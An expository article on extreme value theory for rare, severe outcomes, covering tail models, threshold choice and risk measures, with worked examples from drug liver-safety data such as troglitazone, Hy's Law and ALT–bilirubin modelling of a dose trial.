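# Modelling rare, severe outcomes in medicine and other safety-critical uses of algorithms

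## Why averages miss rare, severe outcomes, and how tails are modelled

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values of a quantity and estimates how often still more extreme ones will occur. Hydrologists use it to set the height of flood defences, and insurers use it to price very large losses. Researchers have since applied it to drug side effects, patients' vital signs, road traffic and the errors of predictive algorithms. In all of these, a few observations can account for most of the harm. Those observations lie in the tail of a distribution, the part that contains its rarest and most extreme values, and the average gives very little information about the tail.

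Suppose that two dosing algorithms each handle 10,000 patients. The first gets every dose wrong by 1 milligram. The second gets 9,999 doses exactly right and one dose wrong by 10,000 milligrams. Both have a mean error of 1 milligram. If a 1-milligram error is harmless and a 10,000-milligram error is fatal, the first algorithm harms nobody and the second kills a patient. The median and the 99th percentile are worse than the mean here, because both are 1 milligram for the first algorithm and 0 for the second, which makes the lethal one look better. The mean squared error does separate them (1 against 10,000), but only if the sample includes the fatal case. A tester who draws 1,000 of the second algorithm's 10,000 cases at random has a 90% chance of missing it and measuring no error at all.

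Training an algorithm usually has the same weakness, because most learning methods choose the model with the smallest average loss on the training examples. A classifier can be wrong on every one of the rarest 0.1% of cases and add only 0.001 to its error rate, so correcting those cases barely improves the average. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026), a survey that joins learning theory to extreme value theory, describes classical algorithms as capturing mainly the regularities near the centre of a distribution. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a US expert committee, similarly found that current components rely on assumptions that "discount rare events". The committee compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical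 systems. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first figure is for a component and the second is for a whole system, but it explains why the committee wanted fault detection and extra sensors around the classifier and did not expect better training alone to close the gap. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that when people work with an algorithm, average gains can also hide rare but severe failures.

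Part of the confusion is that "robust" has two meanings. In statistics, an estimate is robust if a few outliers have little effect on it. If nine patients have a liver-enzyme reading of 30 and a tenth has a reading of 900, the mean is 117 and the median is 30. The median is the better summary if the 900 is a typing error, but if the tenth patient's liver is failing, the median does not reflect the only reading that mattered. Engineers call a system robust if it still performs acceptably when a real extreme case occurs. The National Academies define this property as accurate performance under "a known range of perturbations or disturbances", but an extreme case may well fall outside the known range.

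An analyst who trims the top 1% of readings, caps them, or switches to a loss function that gives large errors less weight will get a steadier fit but lose the observations that show how the system behaves under stress. Averages can also hide severe outcomes. Mean liver-enzyme levels fell among patients taking the diabetes drug troglitazone, although the drug injured some patients' livers. It is sensible to check whether each outlier is an error, keep the genuine ones, and model them separately from the rest of the data.

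### The limits of counting

The obvious alternative to averaging is to count failures. This works well for common failures and badly for rare ones, because the usual count is zero. A rule of thumb known as the rule of three shows how little a zero establishes. If each of n independent cases fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a clean record:

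p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods article, recommends the approximation for samples larger than 30. At n = 30 it gives 0.100, close to the exact value of 0.095. Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule when a feared side effect has not appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, but it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

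A safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, illustrates the rule. The investigators planned for 1,250 patients. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* explains that if none of them had a liver event, there would be 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. This bound is loose, because a harm that affects one patient in 2,000 would be absent from a study of this size more than half of the time. The rule also applies only when no events occur, and the investigators expected about 16 liver events in such a population even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive it.

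Smaller targets quickly become impractical to verify. Bounding a failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure, and the engineers' target of one in a billion takes three billion. The bound is looser for subgroups. If a tenth of the patients are over 80, the upper limit for them is ten times as high as the limit for everyone. These bounds assume that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the investigators followed and for how long, before giving any weight to a report of zero events.

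Counting events also discards information. If an event is defined as an enzyme level at least 3 times the normal limit, a patient who reached 2.9 times the limit and one who stayed at half the limit both count as "no event", even though the first came much closer to having one. Extreme value theory uses the sizes of large values, including those below the event threshold, to estimate how often larger ones will occur.

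### Two limit theorems

What permits this step is that the tails of very different distributions come to resemble one another. Two theorems make the resemblance precise.

The older one, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns block maxima, the largest values in equal groups of observations such as each year's highest reading. Let M be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. As n grows, M usually drifts upwards or crowds against an upper limit, so the theorem applies to M after subtraction of a location and division by a scale, both of which depend on n. If the rescaled maximum settles towards any non-trivial distribution at all, that distribution belongs to a single family with three parameters, the generalised extreme value distribution. For large blocks this gives

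Pr(M ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. The theorem plays the same part for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages, with one difference that matters later. The central limit theorem guarantees convergence for independent draws from any distribution with finite variance. The theorem for maxima only fixes the form of the limit if there is one. Counts that follow a Poisson distribution, to take a familiar case, have maxima with no such limit.

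The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, concerns exceedances, the observations above a high threshold u. The amount by which an exceedance passes the threshold is its excess. Under essentially the same conditions, as u rises towards the top of the distribution, the excesses come to follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has only a scale σ and a shape ξ:

Pr(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

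For ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−x/σ), the exponential distribution. The formulas hold where the expression in brackets is positive.

The two results describe the same tail. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) derives the generalised Pareto distribution from a model in which exceedances arrive at random, as a Poisson process. The distribution of block maxima follows from the same model. The largest value in a block is below x exactly when no observation in the block exceeds x. If the expected number of observations above x is Λ(x), the chance that there are none is exp[−Λ(x)], and when Λ(x) has the generalised Pareto form, this chance has the generalised extreme value form with the same ξ. (The scales differ, because the Pareto scale depends on the threshold.) In practice, the methods keep different data. An analyst who uses yearly maxima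 drops the second-worst day of a terrible year and keeps the worst day of a quiet one, while an analyst who uses a threshold keeps every value above it.

The shape parameter ξ largely determines how the tail behaves. When ξ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each further 2.3σ divides the probability by ten. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually behaves like the power x^(−1/ξ). Doubling the distance then divides the probability by 32 if ξ = 0.2, but only by 2 if ξ = 1. Some sources print the parameter with the opposite sign, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing two estimates.

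Convergence to the limit can be slow. For data from a normal distribution, the theoretical value of the shape parameter ξ is 0, but Belzile and Davison point out that it is approached so slowly that fits give a negative value in practice. They do not regard this as a defect, because an application needs a curve that extrapolates well over the range in question, and the limiting value of ξ may do that worse than the value that suits the range.

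### The steps of a threshold analysis

The analyst chooses u, then fits σ and ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed excesses most probable. In large samples the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, provided that ξ is above −1/2. The formula does not include the total number of observations, so 100 exceedances from a million readings give no more precise an estimate of the shape than 100 from 2,000 readings. Clémençon and Sabourin report that error bounds for learning algorithms trained only on extreme data also shrink as 1/√k, so halving them takes four times as many extremes.

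Next come the checks. The generalised Pareto distribution has a property called threshold stability. If it holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) calls this property the basis for extrapolating beyond the observed records, and it also yields a test. For ξ below 1 the mean excess over v is

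e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

which is a straight line in v. It rises for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential one and falls for a bounded one. A mean-excess plot shows the average excess in the data against a range of thresholds. The advice in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) is to take the lowest threshold above which the plot looks linear, with the warning that this requires subjective judgement. The right-hand end of such a plot rests on a handful of points and swings about, so two competent analysts can easily disagree.

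A companion plot shows the estimated ξ at each threshold, and the estimates should level off. Neither plot shows whether the model fits, so the analyst also draws a quantile plot, which compares the ordered excesses with the values the fitted distribution predicts. Points close to the diagonal indicate a good fit, and the few at the top right deserve the most attention because they are nearest the region of interest. Simulating samples from the fitted model and refitting it to each one gives a band that shows how much scatter to expect.

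If the model passes the checks on its fit, the analyst extrapolates to a return level, the value that observations exceed once, on average, in a stated number of patients, years or other units. The estimate needs an interval, but a symmetric one is misleading because estimates of high quantiles usually have skewed sampling distributions, and the true value may lie much further above the estimate than below it. It is better to base the interval on repeated resampling or on the profile likelihood, which measures how much the fit worsens as the return level moves away from its best estimate. Calculating probabilities from the best parameter estimates alone, without accounting for their uncertainty, tends to understate the probability of values beyond the data.

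The hardest of these steps is choosing the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary observations that the generalised Pareto form approximates poorly, which biases the estimates, while a high threshold leaves few exceedances and makes the estimates more variable. A fixed rule such as "always use the top 5%" does not resolve this, because in theory the share of data kept should shrink as the sample grows. In practice, Belzile and Davison recommend at least 20 or so exceedances whatever the sample size.

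The review applied most of its 40-odd selection procedures to 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 mm, recorded in Padua, Italy, during the summers of 1878 to 2016. Fourteen procedures that use the generalised Pareto distribution or an extension of it kept between 34 and 663 exceedances. Their estimates of the shape parameter ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year return level ranged only from 108 to 125 mm.

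That agreement is only partly reassuring, because the record covers 139 summers and a 100-year level requires hardly any extrapolation. When extended to a 10,000-year level, two of the published fits, with shapes of 0.08 and 0.24, give roughly 220 mm and 400 mm. The choice of estimator also mattered. Another 21 procedures, nearly all built on Hill's estimator, which assumes a heavy tail, gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest figure cannot be right, since about 45 days in the record were wetter.

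In simulations, where the true answer is known, Belzile and Davison found that no procedure for choosing a threshold was best for every distribution. Even a procedure given the true quantile usually selected a threshold between the 87th and 90th percentiles, and the variability of the estimates mattered about as much as the choice of threshold. They ask whether the search for a correct threshold is misguided, since most distributions pass gradually from bulk to tail and have none. A reader of an applied study should therefore look for results at several thresholds and distrust a conclusion that holds at only one.

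### A worked extrapolation

Suppose that 5% of readings exceed the threshold and that the fitted scale is 10. The level that a share p of all readings exceeds is, in the form given by *Bayesian analysis of extreme values in economic indexes and climate data* (2019),

x(p) = u + (σ/ξ)[(0.05/p)^ξ − 1]

and for ξ = 0 it is u + σ ln(0.05/p). For a level that readings exceed once in 10,000, p is 0.0001 and the ratio 0.05/p is 500. With ξ = 0.2, the power 500^0.2 is 3.47, and the level lies (10/0.2) × 2.47, or about 123, above the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for three shapes and four degrees of rarity. All values are distances above the threshold.

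| Shape ξ | Once in 100 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 | Mean beyond the once-in-10,000 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14 | 27 | 36 | 44 | 38 |
| 0 | 16 | 39 | 62 | 108 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 59 | 123 | 385 | 167 |

The three tails are almost indistinguishable at the once-in-100 level. At the once-in-a-million level, the largest value is nearly nine times the smallest, and the bounded tail has almost reached its limit of 50. Analysts have plenty of data on the more common outcomes, but those data do little to show which curve is right for the rare, severe ones.

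With 1,000 readings there are 50 exceedances, and if the estimated shape is 0, its standard error is about 0.14. The 95% interval, roughly −0.28 to 0.28, covers all three rows of the table, so this sample is too small to tell them apart. With 10,000 readings and 500 exceedances, the interval narrows to about ±0.09. The once-in-10,000 level then lies between 48 and 83 if the scale is held at 10, though a proper interval would let the scale vary as well. Even a sample as long as the return period therefore leaves the level uncertain by a factor of nearly two. Readings can also exceed the true once-in-10,000 level, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent readings does so is 63%.

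Risk managers in finance have their own names for the quantities in the table. The value at risk is a high quantile of loss, the loss exceeded in a stated share of cases. If the readings are losses, the once-in-10,000 level is the value at risk for a share of 0.01%. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst stated share of cases, and the last column gives it for the same 0.01%. Other authors call it expected shortfall, as *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) does. Notation differs as well: some works label the measures by the share in the tail and others, such as *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk* (2023), by the share below it, so that "5%" in one is "95%" in the other. Above the threshold the CVaR follows from the value at risk x:

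CVaR = u + (x − u + σ)/(1 − ξ)

With ξ = 0.2 this is (123 + 10)/0.8, or about 167, above the threshold.

Value at risk is the threshold at which the worst cases begin, while CVaR measures how bad those cases are on average. For the worst 1% of cases, the value at risk is 1 milligram for the harmless dosing algorithm and 0 for the lethal one, so a safety rule based on value at risk would choose the lethal one. The CVaR is 1 milligram for the harmless algorithm and 100 for the lethal one, because the single error of 10,000 milligrams is averaged over the worst 100 cases. Because CVaR is sensitive to such errors, some researchers choose between treatments by optimising it directly.

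The sensitivity has a price, which appears in the denominator 1 − ξ. As ξ approaches 1 the CVaR grows without limit. With ξ = 0.9 in the worked example, the once-in-10,000 level is about 2,970 above the threshold and the mean beyond it about 29,800. At ξ = 1 the mean no longer exists as a finite number. To see why, note that the mean of a positive quantity is the area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities. For ξ = 1 the curve is 1/(1 + x/σ), and the area under it up to a point X is

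σ ln(1 + X/σ)

which increases for ever as X does. For ξ above 1 the curve falls more slowly still. More generally, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes, the average of the p-th power of a generalised Pareto variable is finite only if ξ is below 1/p, so the variance is already infinite from ξ = 1/2 upwards.

Even when the mean of the distribution is infinite, each loss is finite and so is the average of any sample. But that average does not settle down as data accumulate, because it jumps with each new record loss, and the largest loss continues to dominate the total. Fits to the death tolls of past epidemics have produced shape parameters that imply an infinite mean. The value at risk remains finite for any ξ, so it is the safer quantity to report in such cases, unless the analyst can build a physical upper limit, such as the size of the population, into the model.

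### Assumptions behind the extrapolation

The formulas return an estimate for any p, however small, but its validity depends on conditions that can be only partly checked using the exceedances.

The data and future cases must all come from one stable distribution. This condition often fails in medicine. The National Academies describe models that lose accuracy on scans from a different make of MRI machine, and systems for pneumonia and retinal disease that perform poorly at other hospitals. A tail estimated at one hospital may therefore be useless at another. Analysts can adjust for known changes, but not for unknown future ones. They can split the data into roughly uniform periods, as Belzile and Davison did by keeping only the summer months, or let the threshold and parameters depend on season, age or other variables.

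The observations must also be independent, or the analyst must correct for their dependence. Extremes tend to come in clusters. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously high now will probably have a high reading a minute later. If exceedances arrive in clusters of four on average, 500 of them carry roughly as much information as 125 independent ones, and the standard error of the shape is double what it would be if all 500 were independent. One correction is to keep only the highest value in each cluster. Another is to estimate the extremal index, which is the reciprocal of the average cluster size (here 0.25), and adjust the return level for it. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, serial dependence had little effect on which threshold the procedures chose, but ignoring it caused a large bias in the return levels.

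Extrapolation also requires the tail to be regular, meaning that the behaviour just above the threshold continues beyond the largest observation. This is plausible for rainfall, but less so for a patient whose body compensates for blood loss up to a point and then collapses, or for software that handles growing inputs well until it reaches a memory limit. A goodness-of-fit test cannot rule out an abrupt change beyond the largest observation, because there are no data there.

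Finally, the data must include the kinds of case that matter. Ten thousand readings from adults do not describe the tail for newborns, and near misses between cars on a motorway are weak evidence about pedestrians. The National Academies say that the validity of learned components likewise depends on training data that cover all the important directions of variation, and that nobody can check this coverage before deployment. Adding more cases of the same kinds does not fill the gaps, but it narrows the interval around the return level and so makes the estimate look more certain.

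## Liver injury in drug trials

When a drug reaches the market, its developers usually have data on a few thousand patients, from which they must judge whether it will occasionally cause liver failure. The National Academies' workshop report *Biomarkers of Acute Idiosyncratic Hepatocellular Injury in Clinical Trials* describes liver damage as the side effect that most often leads regulators to reject, restrict or withdraw a drug. The usual warning sign is a rise in alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. Each laboratory sets an upper limit of normal for ALT, typically a high percentile of readings from healthy people, and trial reports give large readings as multiples of that limit.

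### Troglitazone

The diabetes drug troglitazone went on sale in the United States in 1997. In trials, the largest ALT readings among patients who took it suggested that it harmed the liver, although their mean ALT fell, which on its own would suggest a benefit. Misbin (1999), in *Medical Officer's Review of New Drug Application 21-071*, tabulated the largest readings while assessing a related drug, rosiglitazone, for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

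| ALT above the upper limit of normal | Troglitazone, 2,510 patients | Of these, taken off the drug | Rosiglitazone, 4,421 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times | 48 (1.9%) | 23 | 11 (0.25%) |
| More than 8 times | 22 (0.9%) | 14 | 2 (0.05%) |
| More than 30 times | 5 (0.2%) | 5 | 0 |

Some accounts of the case give the troglitazone totals as 23, 14 and 5. Those numbers match Misbin's column for patients taken off the drug, and they omit another 25 patients who exceeded 3 times the limit but stayed on it. The revised drug label, reprinted as *Warnings from new Rezulin package liner*, also gives a total of 48 patients above 3 times the limit, but it lists 19 above 8 times the limit rather than 22. In the placebo group, 3 of 475 patients (0.6%) exceeded 3 times the limit.

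It is easy to see how the mean could fall. Misbin used an upper limit of 34 units per litre (U/L), so 30 times the limit is 1,020. Five patients with readings of 1,020 raise the mean of 2,510 patients by about 2 U/L, and a fall of 3 U/L in everybody else more than cancels this. Mean ALT also fell in patients taking rosiglitazone alone, by 5 U/L. The means therefore did not separate the two drugs, while the share of patients above 8 times the limit differed by a factor of almost 20. (The comparison slightly flatters rosiglitazone, because its investigators already knew about troglitazone and may have stopped treatment sooner.)

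Counting patients above 3 times the limit was not enough either. The FDA knew before approval that about 2% of patients had crossed that threshold, but it later said it had not appreciated how far above it many of them had gone. There were 48 patients above 3 times the limit and 5 above 30 times, so a tenfold rise in the level reduced the number of patients by about a factor of ten. If the tail continued this way, its shape parameter ξ would be near 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five patients at the top, but a few enormous values were clearly to be expected.

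The expected severe cases appeared once the drug was in general use. LiverTox, a reference work of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), puts the rate of clinically significant injury at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients. It lists at least two dozen cases of liver failure that led to death or a need for transplant before the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000. In a 1999 letter summarised by the NIH, Misbin described a patient who died after their ALT rose from 89 to 933 U/L between weeks 57 and 90. The first reading was below 3 times the upper limit of normal, and Misbin advised doctors to follow every elevation closely.

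### Hy's Law and the size of trials

A high ALT reading shows that liver cells are leaking, but the liver has ample spare capacity and may recover even if the patient keeps taking the drug. Bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver clears from the blood, is a better sign of lost function because it builds up only after much of that capacity is gone. Hyman Zimmerman, an American liver specialist, observed that at least 10% of patients with jaundice from liver-cell damage caused by a drug died. This became known as Hy's Law, and later patient series in Sweden and Spain found about the same rate of death or transplantation.

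The FDA turned Hy's Law into a test for trials. A patient counts as a Hy's Law case if ALT exceeds 3 times its upper limit of normal and bilirubin exceeds 2 times its own. Doctors must find no likelier cause, such as viral hepatitis, and no sign that blocked bile flow explains the bilirubin, which they check by measuring another enzyme, alkaline phosphatase. The drug must also raise ALT above 3 times the limit more often than the control treatment does. Data on 18,672 participants in 28 GlaxoSmithKline trials yielded almost the same thresholds, at 3.4 and 2.1 times.

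Such a test helps mostly because Hy's Law cases are more common than deaths. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000 through liver failure. A trial as large as troglitazone's, with 2,510 patients, would have a 78% chance of recording no such deaths. But if one Hy's Law case in ten is fatal, the cases occur in about one patient in 1,000, and the chance of recording none falls to 8%. For a drug that kills one patient in 100,000, the chance of recording no cases is again 78%. The National Academies' liver report gives 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 as the typical range for fatal injury of this kind, so a trial of a few thousand people will detect the danger in some of these drugs but not all.

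The FDA takes even a few cases seriously. The same report describes a drug for which 2 of roughly 4,000 trial patients had raised ALT and bilirubin together. Multiplying that rate by 10% gives an estimate of one death per 20,000 patients, though with only two cases the 95% interval runs from about one in 5,500 to one in 165,000. The FDA asked the company for a further safety study in which 10,000 patients would take the drug for a year and another 10,000 would take a comparison treatment.

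In practice, Hy's Law cases are rarer than this arithmetic suggests. An FDA review of 26 drug applications, 13 of them for drugs known to harm the liver, found few such cases in the trials. One reason is that protocols require investigators to stop treatment when ALT passes a set level. This protects patients, but those who recover before their bilirubin rises don't count as Hy's Law cases, so the trial loses evidence of the drug's risk.

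ALT is raised far more often, so it gives more data, but it is not specific. About 25% of Alzheimer's patients who took tacrine in trials exceeded 3 times the upper limit of normal and 2% exceeded 20 times, yet tacrine very rarely causes severe liver injury. Even so, counting patients with raised ALT has some value. *A pre-marketing ALT signal predicts post-marketing liver safety* compared trial records with later safety reports and checked whether the share of patients reaching 3 times the limit was at least 1.2 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo. Of the drugs with such an excess, 71% later had a liver safety signal, compared with 10% of those without it. Troglitazone's excess was 1.3 points. Any more elaborate model has to predict better than this simple subtraction.

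### Modelling one enzyme

Southworth and Heffernan (2012), in *Extreme value modelling of laboratory safety data from clinical studies*, tried to predict severe reactions from the size of the largest liver readings. They used a randomised, double-blind trial in which 606 patients each took one of four doses of a drug, labelled A to D from lowest to highest, with about 150 patients on each dose. The readings are public, without the drug's name, in the R Project's *Liver related laboratory data*. They include four liver measurements for each patient from before the six-week treatment and four from after it.

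The first step removes differences that existed before treatment. A patient who starts with a high ALT will probably end with one, drug or no drug. Southworth and Heffernan therefore regressed the logarithm of the later reading on the logarithm of the earlier one and on dose, coded 1 to 4:

log(ALT after) = a + b log(ALT before) + c × dose + r

The residual r is the part of the reading that neither the baseline nor the average effect of dose explains. Because the scale is logarithmic, a residual of 3 means ALT was about 20 times as high as expected (e³ ≈ 20).

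Ordinary regression is unsuitable for this step because it minimises squared errors, so a few very large readings would pull the line towards themselves and shrink their own residuals. Robust regression limits this by giving distant points little or no weight. Such methods can hide rare harms, but here the line is meant to describe ordinary patients, and the residuals of unusual patients are still measured in full.

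The second step fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest residuals. Southworth and Heffernan set the threshold at the 70th percentile, which leaves about 180 exceedances, or about 45 per dose. This threshold is low compared with those in the rainfall studies, but the 95th percentile would have left about eight patients per dose.

The third step lets the tail depend on dose. Separate fits for the four groups would need eight parameters from 180 observations. In the model that fitted best, all doses share one scale, and the shape changes along a straight line:

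ξ(dose) = ξ₀ + ξ₁ × dose

That leaves three parameters, so the data from patients on lower doses help to determine the tail at the top dose, but the model assumes that the shape changes steadily from A to D. When Southworth later repeated the fit with a threshold at the 60th percentile, a model in which both scale and shape varied with dose did slightly better than models in which only one varied. He kept the model in which only the shape varied and reported that the alternatives would not have led to wildly different conclusions.

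The last step turns the fitted tail back into ALT readings. Southworth and Heffernan used Bayesian methods, which produce many plausible sets of parameter values rather than a single best one. For each set, they drew a baseline reading at random from the trial's patients, computed the expected later reading, added a residual from the fitted tail and reversed the logarithm. The spread of the results reflects both uncertainty about the parameters and differences between patients.

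At dose D, the model's 1,000-patient return level was more than 50 times the upper limit of normal (36 U/L), so about one patient in 1,000 would have an ALT above 1,800 U/L. The estimated probability that a patient on dose D would exceed 20 times the limit was about 1 in 400. A standard toxicity scale classes elevations above that threshold as life-threatening. Dose A gave no obvious cause for concern.

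If 1 in 400 patients exceeds 20 times the limit, there is a 69% chance that nobody in a group of 150 will. An analyst who only counted cases would then find none and, by the rule of three, could put only an upper bound of 1 in 50 on the rate. The tail model gives an estimate of the rate instead.

### How far to trust the estimate

Severe liver events such as jaundice and hepatitis are known to affect about 1 in 500 patients on dose D, and there is no evidence of them at dose A. The closeness of this figure to 1 in 400 is weaker support than it looks, because 1 in 400 is the rate of an enzyme reading, not an illness. If the drug had behaved like tacrine, hardly any severe illness would have followed the same enzyme readings. The trial also lasted only six weeks. Injury from troglitazone typically took one to six months to appear, so a trial that short would have missed much of it. Most importantly,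 this is only one drug, and its reputation was already known. A fair test would apply the method to many past trials of harmful and harmless drugs and compare its record with that of the simple count.

The 90% interval for the return level at dose D is more troubling, because it includes ALT values that no patient could reach. Long before then the patient would feel ill and stop taking the drug, a doctor would intervene, or the patient would die. The cause lies in the logarithm. Let R be the factor by which a reading exceeds its threshold. If log R follows a generalised Pareto distribution, then

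Pr(R > x) = [1 + (ξ/σ) ln x]^(−1/ξ)

When ξ = 0, this probability is x^(−1/σ), an ordinary heavy tail for ALT itself. When ξ is positive, it falls as a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x, so ALT has an infinite mean however small ξ is.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose that σ is 0.3 and that 30% of patients exceed the threshold. The 1,000-patient level is then 5.5 times the threshold value if ξ is 0, 93 times if ξ is 0.3, and about 18,000 times if ξ is 0.5. Even if all 180 exceedances share the same ξ, an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.1. With σ held fixed, the 95% interval for ξ gives a 1,000-patient level between 11 times and more than 10,000 times the threshold value.

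This problem affects probabilities less than return levels. Under the same assumptions, the chance of exceeding 20 times the threshold value is between about 1 in 2,800 and 1 in 120. That range is wide, but a safety committee can use it, unlike a return level that might be several times a fatal level. The probability of crossing a level that doctors already consider dangerous is therefore the better summary of such a model. Building in a physical maximum for ALT would also help, although someone would have to choose it.

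The tail includes high readings from every cause, not only the drug. Of the 11 rosiglitazone patients above 3 times the limit in Misbin's table, one had recently received the anaesthetic halothane, one had just increased her dose of a cholesterol drug, and one reportedly had a viral infection. Reviewers can weigh such explanations patient by patient. In a group of 150, one unrecognised case of hepatitis could noticeably raise the estimated shape of the tail. Because the shape follows a line across the doses, that case would also affect the predictions for the other groups.

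### Modelling two measurements together

Hy's Law requires both ALT and bilirubin to be high, so a model of ALT alone cannot estimate how often patients will meet it. Multiplying the separate probabilities of high ALT and high bilirubin would be right only if the two measurements were independent. If liver damage raises both, the true joint probability could be many times higher. Southworth and Heffernan's *Multivariate extreme value modelling of laboratory safety data from clinical studies* (2012) addresses this problem using a method that Heffernan and the statistician Jonathan Tawn published in 2004, which describes how one variable behaves when another is extreme.

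It first puts ALT and bilirubin on a common scale to remove differences in their units and tails. It converts each reading to a value on the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails. The conversion uses the reading's rank among the trial's readings or, above a threshold, its position in a fitted generalised Pareto tail. On this scale, the probability of exceeding a level y above zero is ½e^(−y), so a value of 5 is in the top 0.34% of patients for either variable.

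Write Y₁ for ALT and Y₂ for bilirubin on this scale. Whenever Y₁ is above a high threshold, the model says that

Y₂ = αY₁ + Y₁^β Z

The parameter α, between −1 and 1, sets how far bilirubin tends to rise with ALT. The parameter β, which is below 1, sets how the scatter changes as ALT rises, and Z is a random residual. For a patient with Y₁ = 5, if α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and Z = 0.3, then Y₂ = 2 + 0.67 = 2.67, which puts the patient's bilirubin in the top 3.5%. If α and β are both 0, an extreme ALT reading gives no information about bilirubin. If α is 1 and β is 0, the two measurements reach their extremes together, however high the level. Between those cases, the two may be clearly related at moderate levels, but the chance that an extreme ALT comes with an equally extreme bilirubin shrinks towards zero as the level rises. Many older models of joint extremes allow only complete independence or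 lasting dependence, and the choice between them can determine the estimated risk of a rare event.

The analyst estimates α and β by maximum likelihood, assuming for this step only that Z is normally distributed, and then uses the observed residuals instead of a normal distribution. A simulation draws an extreme ALT value and one of these residuals, calculates bilirubin from the formula, and converts ALT and bilirubin back to ordinary units. After many repetitions, the share of simulated patients who meet both limits estimates the probability. The weak point in a small trial is the residuals, because a dose group of 150 patients supplies only a few dozen and the simulation reuses them at ALT levels that no patient reached.

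Southworth and Heffernan's abstract reports "unexpected extremal relationships" between the laboratory variables. *Stochastic Ordering under Conditional Modelling of Extreme Values* (Papastathopoulos and Tawn, 2012) gives a more specific account. Joint elevations of ALT and bilirubin became more probable as the dose rose, but Southworth and Heffernan attributed this to the larger number of patients with high ALT in the upper dose groups, not to an effect on bilirubin or a stronger link between the two measurements. This result is awkward for a test of liver failure, because the link with bilirubin is what distinguishes a dangerous drug from one like tacrine.

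### Imposing an order on the doses

Papastathopoulos and Tawn reanalysed the same trial to study the link between ALT and bilirubin. They reasoned from the biology behind Hy's Law. Mild damage releases ALT but leaves the liver able to clear bilirubin, so the two should be unrelated, while severe damage raises both. If a drug does more harm at higher doses, the dependence between extreme levels of ALT and bilirubin should therefore strengthen from dose A to dose D.

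The raw data do not have this pattern. After adjustment for baseline, the rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.14 at dose A, −0.06 at B, −0.08 at C and 0.05 at D. The association was strongest at the lowest dose. Papastathopoulos and Tawn regard this as sampling variation, which is reasonable, since a correlation estimated from 150 patients has a standard error of about 0.08.

Their remedy is to require the expected order in the fitted model. For any ALT value above a high level v, each quantile of bilirubin must be at least as high at dose B as at dose A, and likewise from B to C and from C to D. In terms of the model, the condition for the first pair at a given quantile is

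(α_B − α_A)x + x^(β_B) z_B − x^(β_A) z_A ≥ 0 for all x > v

where z_A and z_B are the corresponding quantiles of the two residual distributions. For very large x the first term dominates, so α_B cannot be smaller than α_A. The left-hand side has at most two turning points, and the software only has to check its value there and at v. In numerical trials, it was enough to impose the condition on the smallest and largest residuals, because the quantiles in between then satisfied it as well.

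A constraint like this can help when it is true, because it rules out parameter values that fit the data well only because of noise. Papastathopoulos and Tawn measured the benefit in 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 500 extreme pairs per curve and an ordering that truly held. When the variables were related but did not reach their extremes together, the constraint cut the typical error of an estimated quantile by up to 29%. When they did reach their extremes together, it increased the error by up to 31%. The liver data appear to be of the first kind, which favours using the constraint. But each simulated curve had more than three times as many extreme pairs as the real trial had patients on any dose.

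The authors also tested whether the trial data were compatible with the ordering. They compared the best fit under the constraint with the best fit without it, and used simulation to estimate how much the two fits would differ by chance. The p-value was about 0.43 for bilirubin given extreme ALT and 0.15 for ALT given extreme bilirubin, so neither test rejected the ordering at the 5% level.

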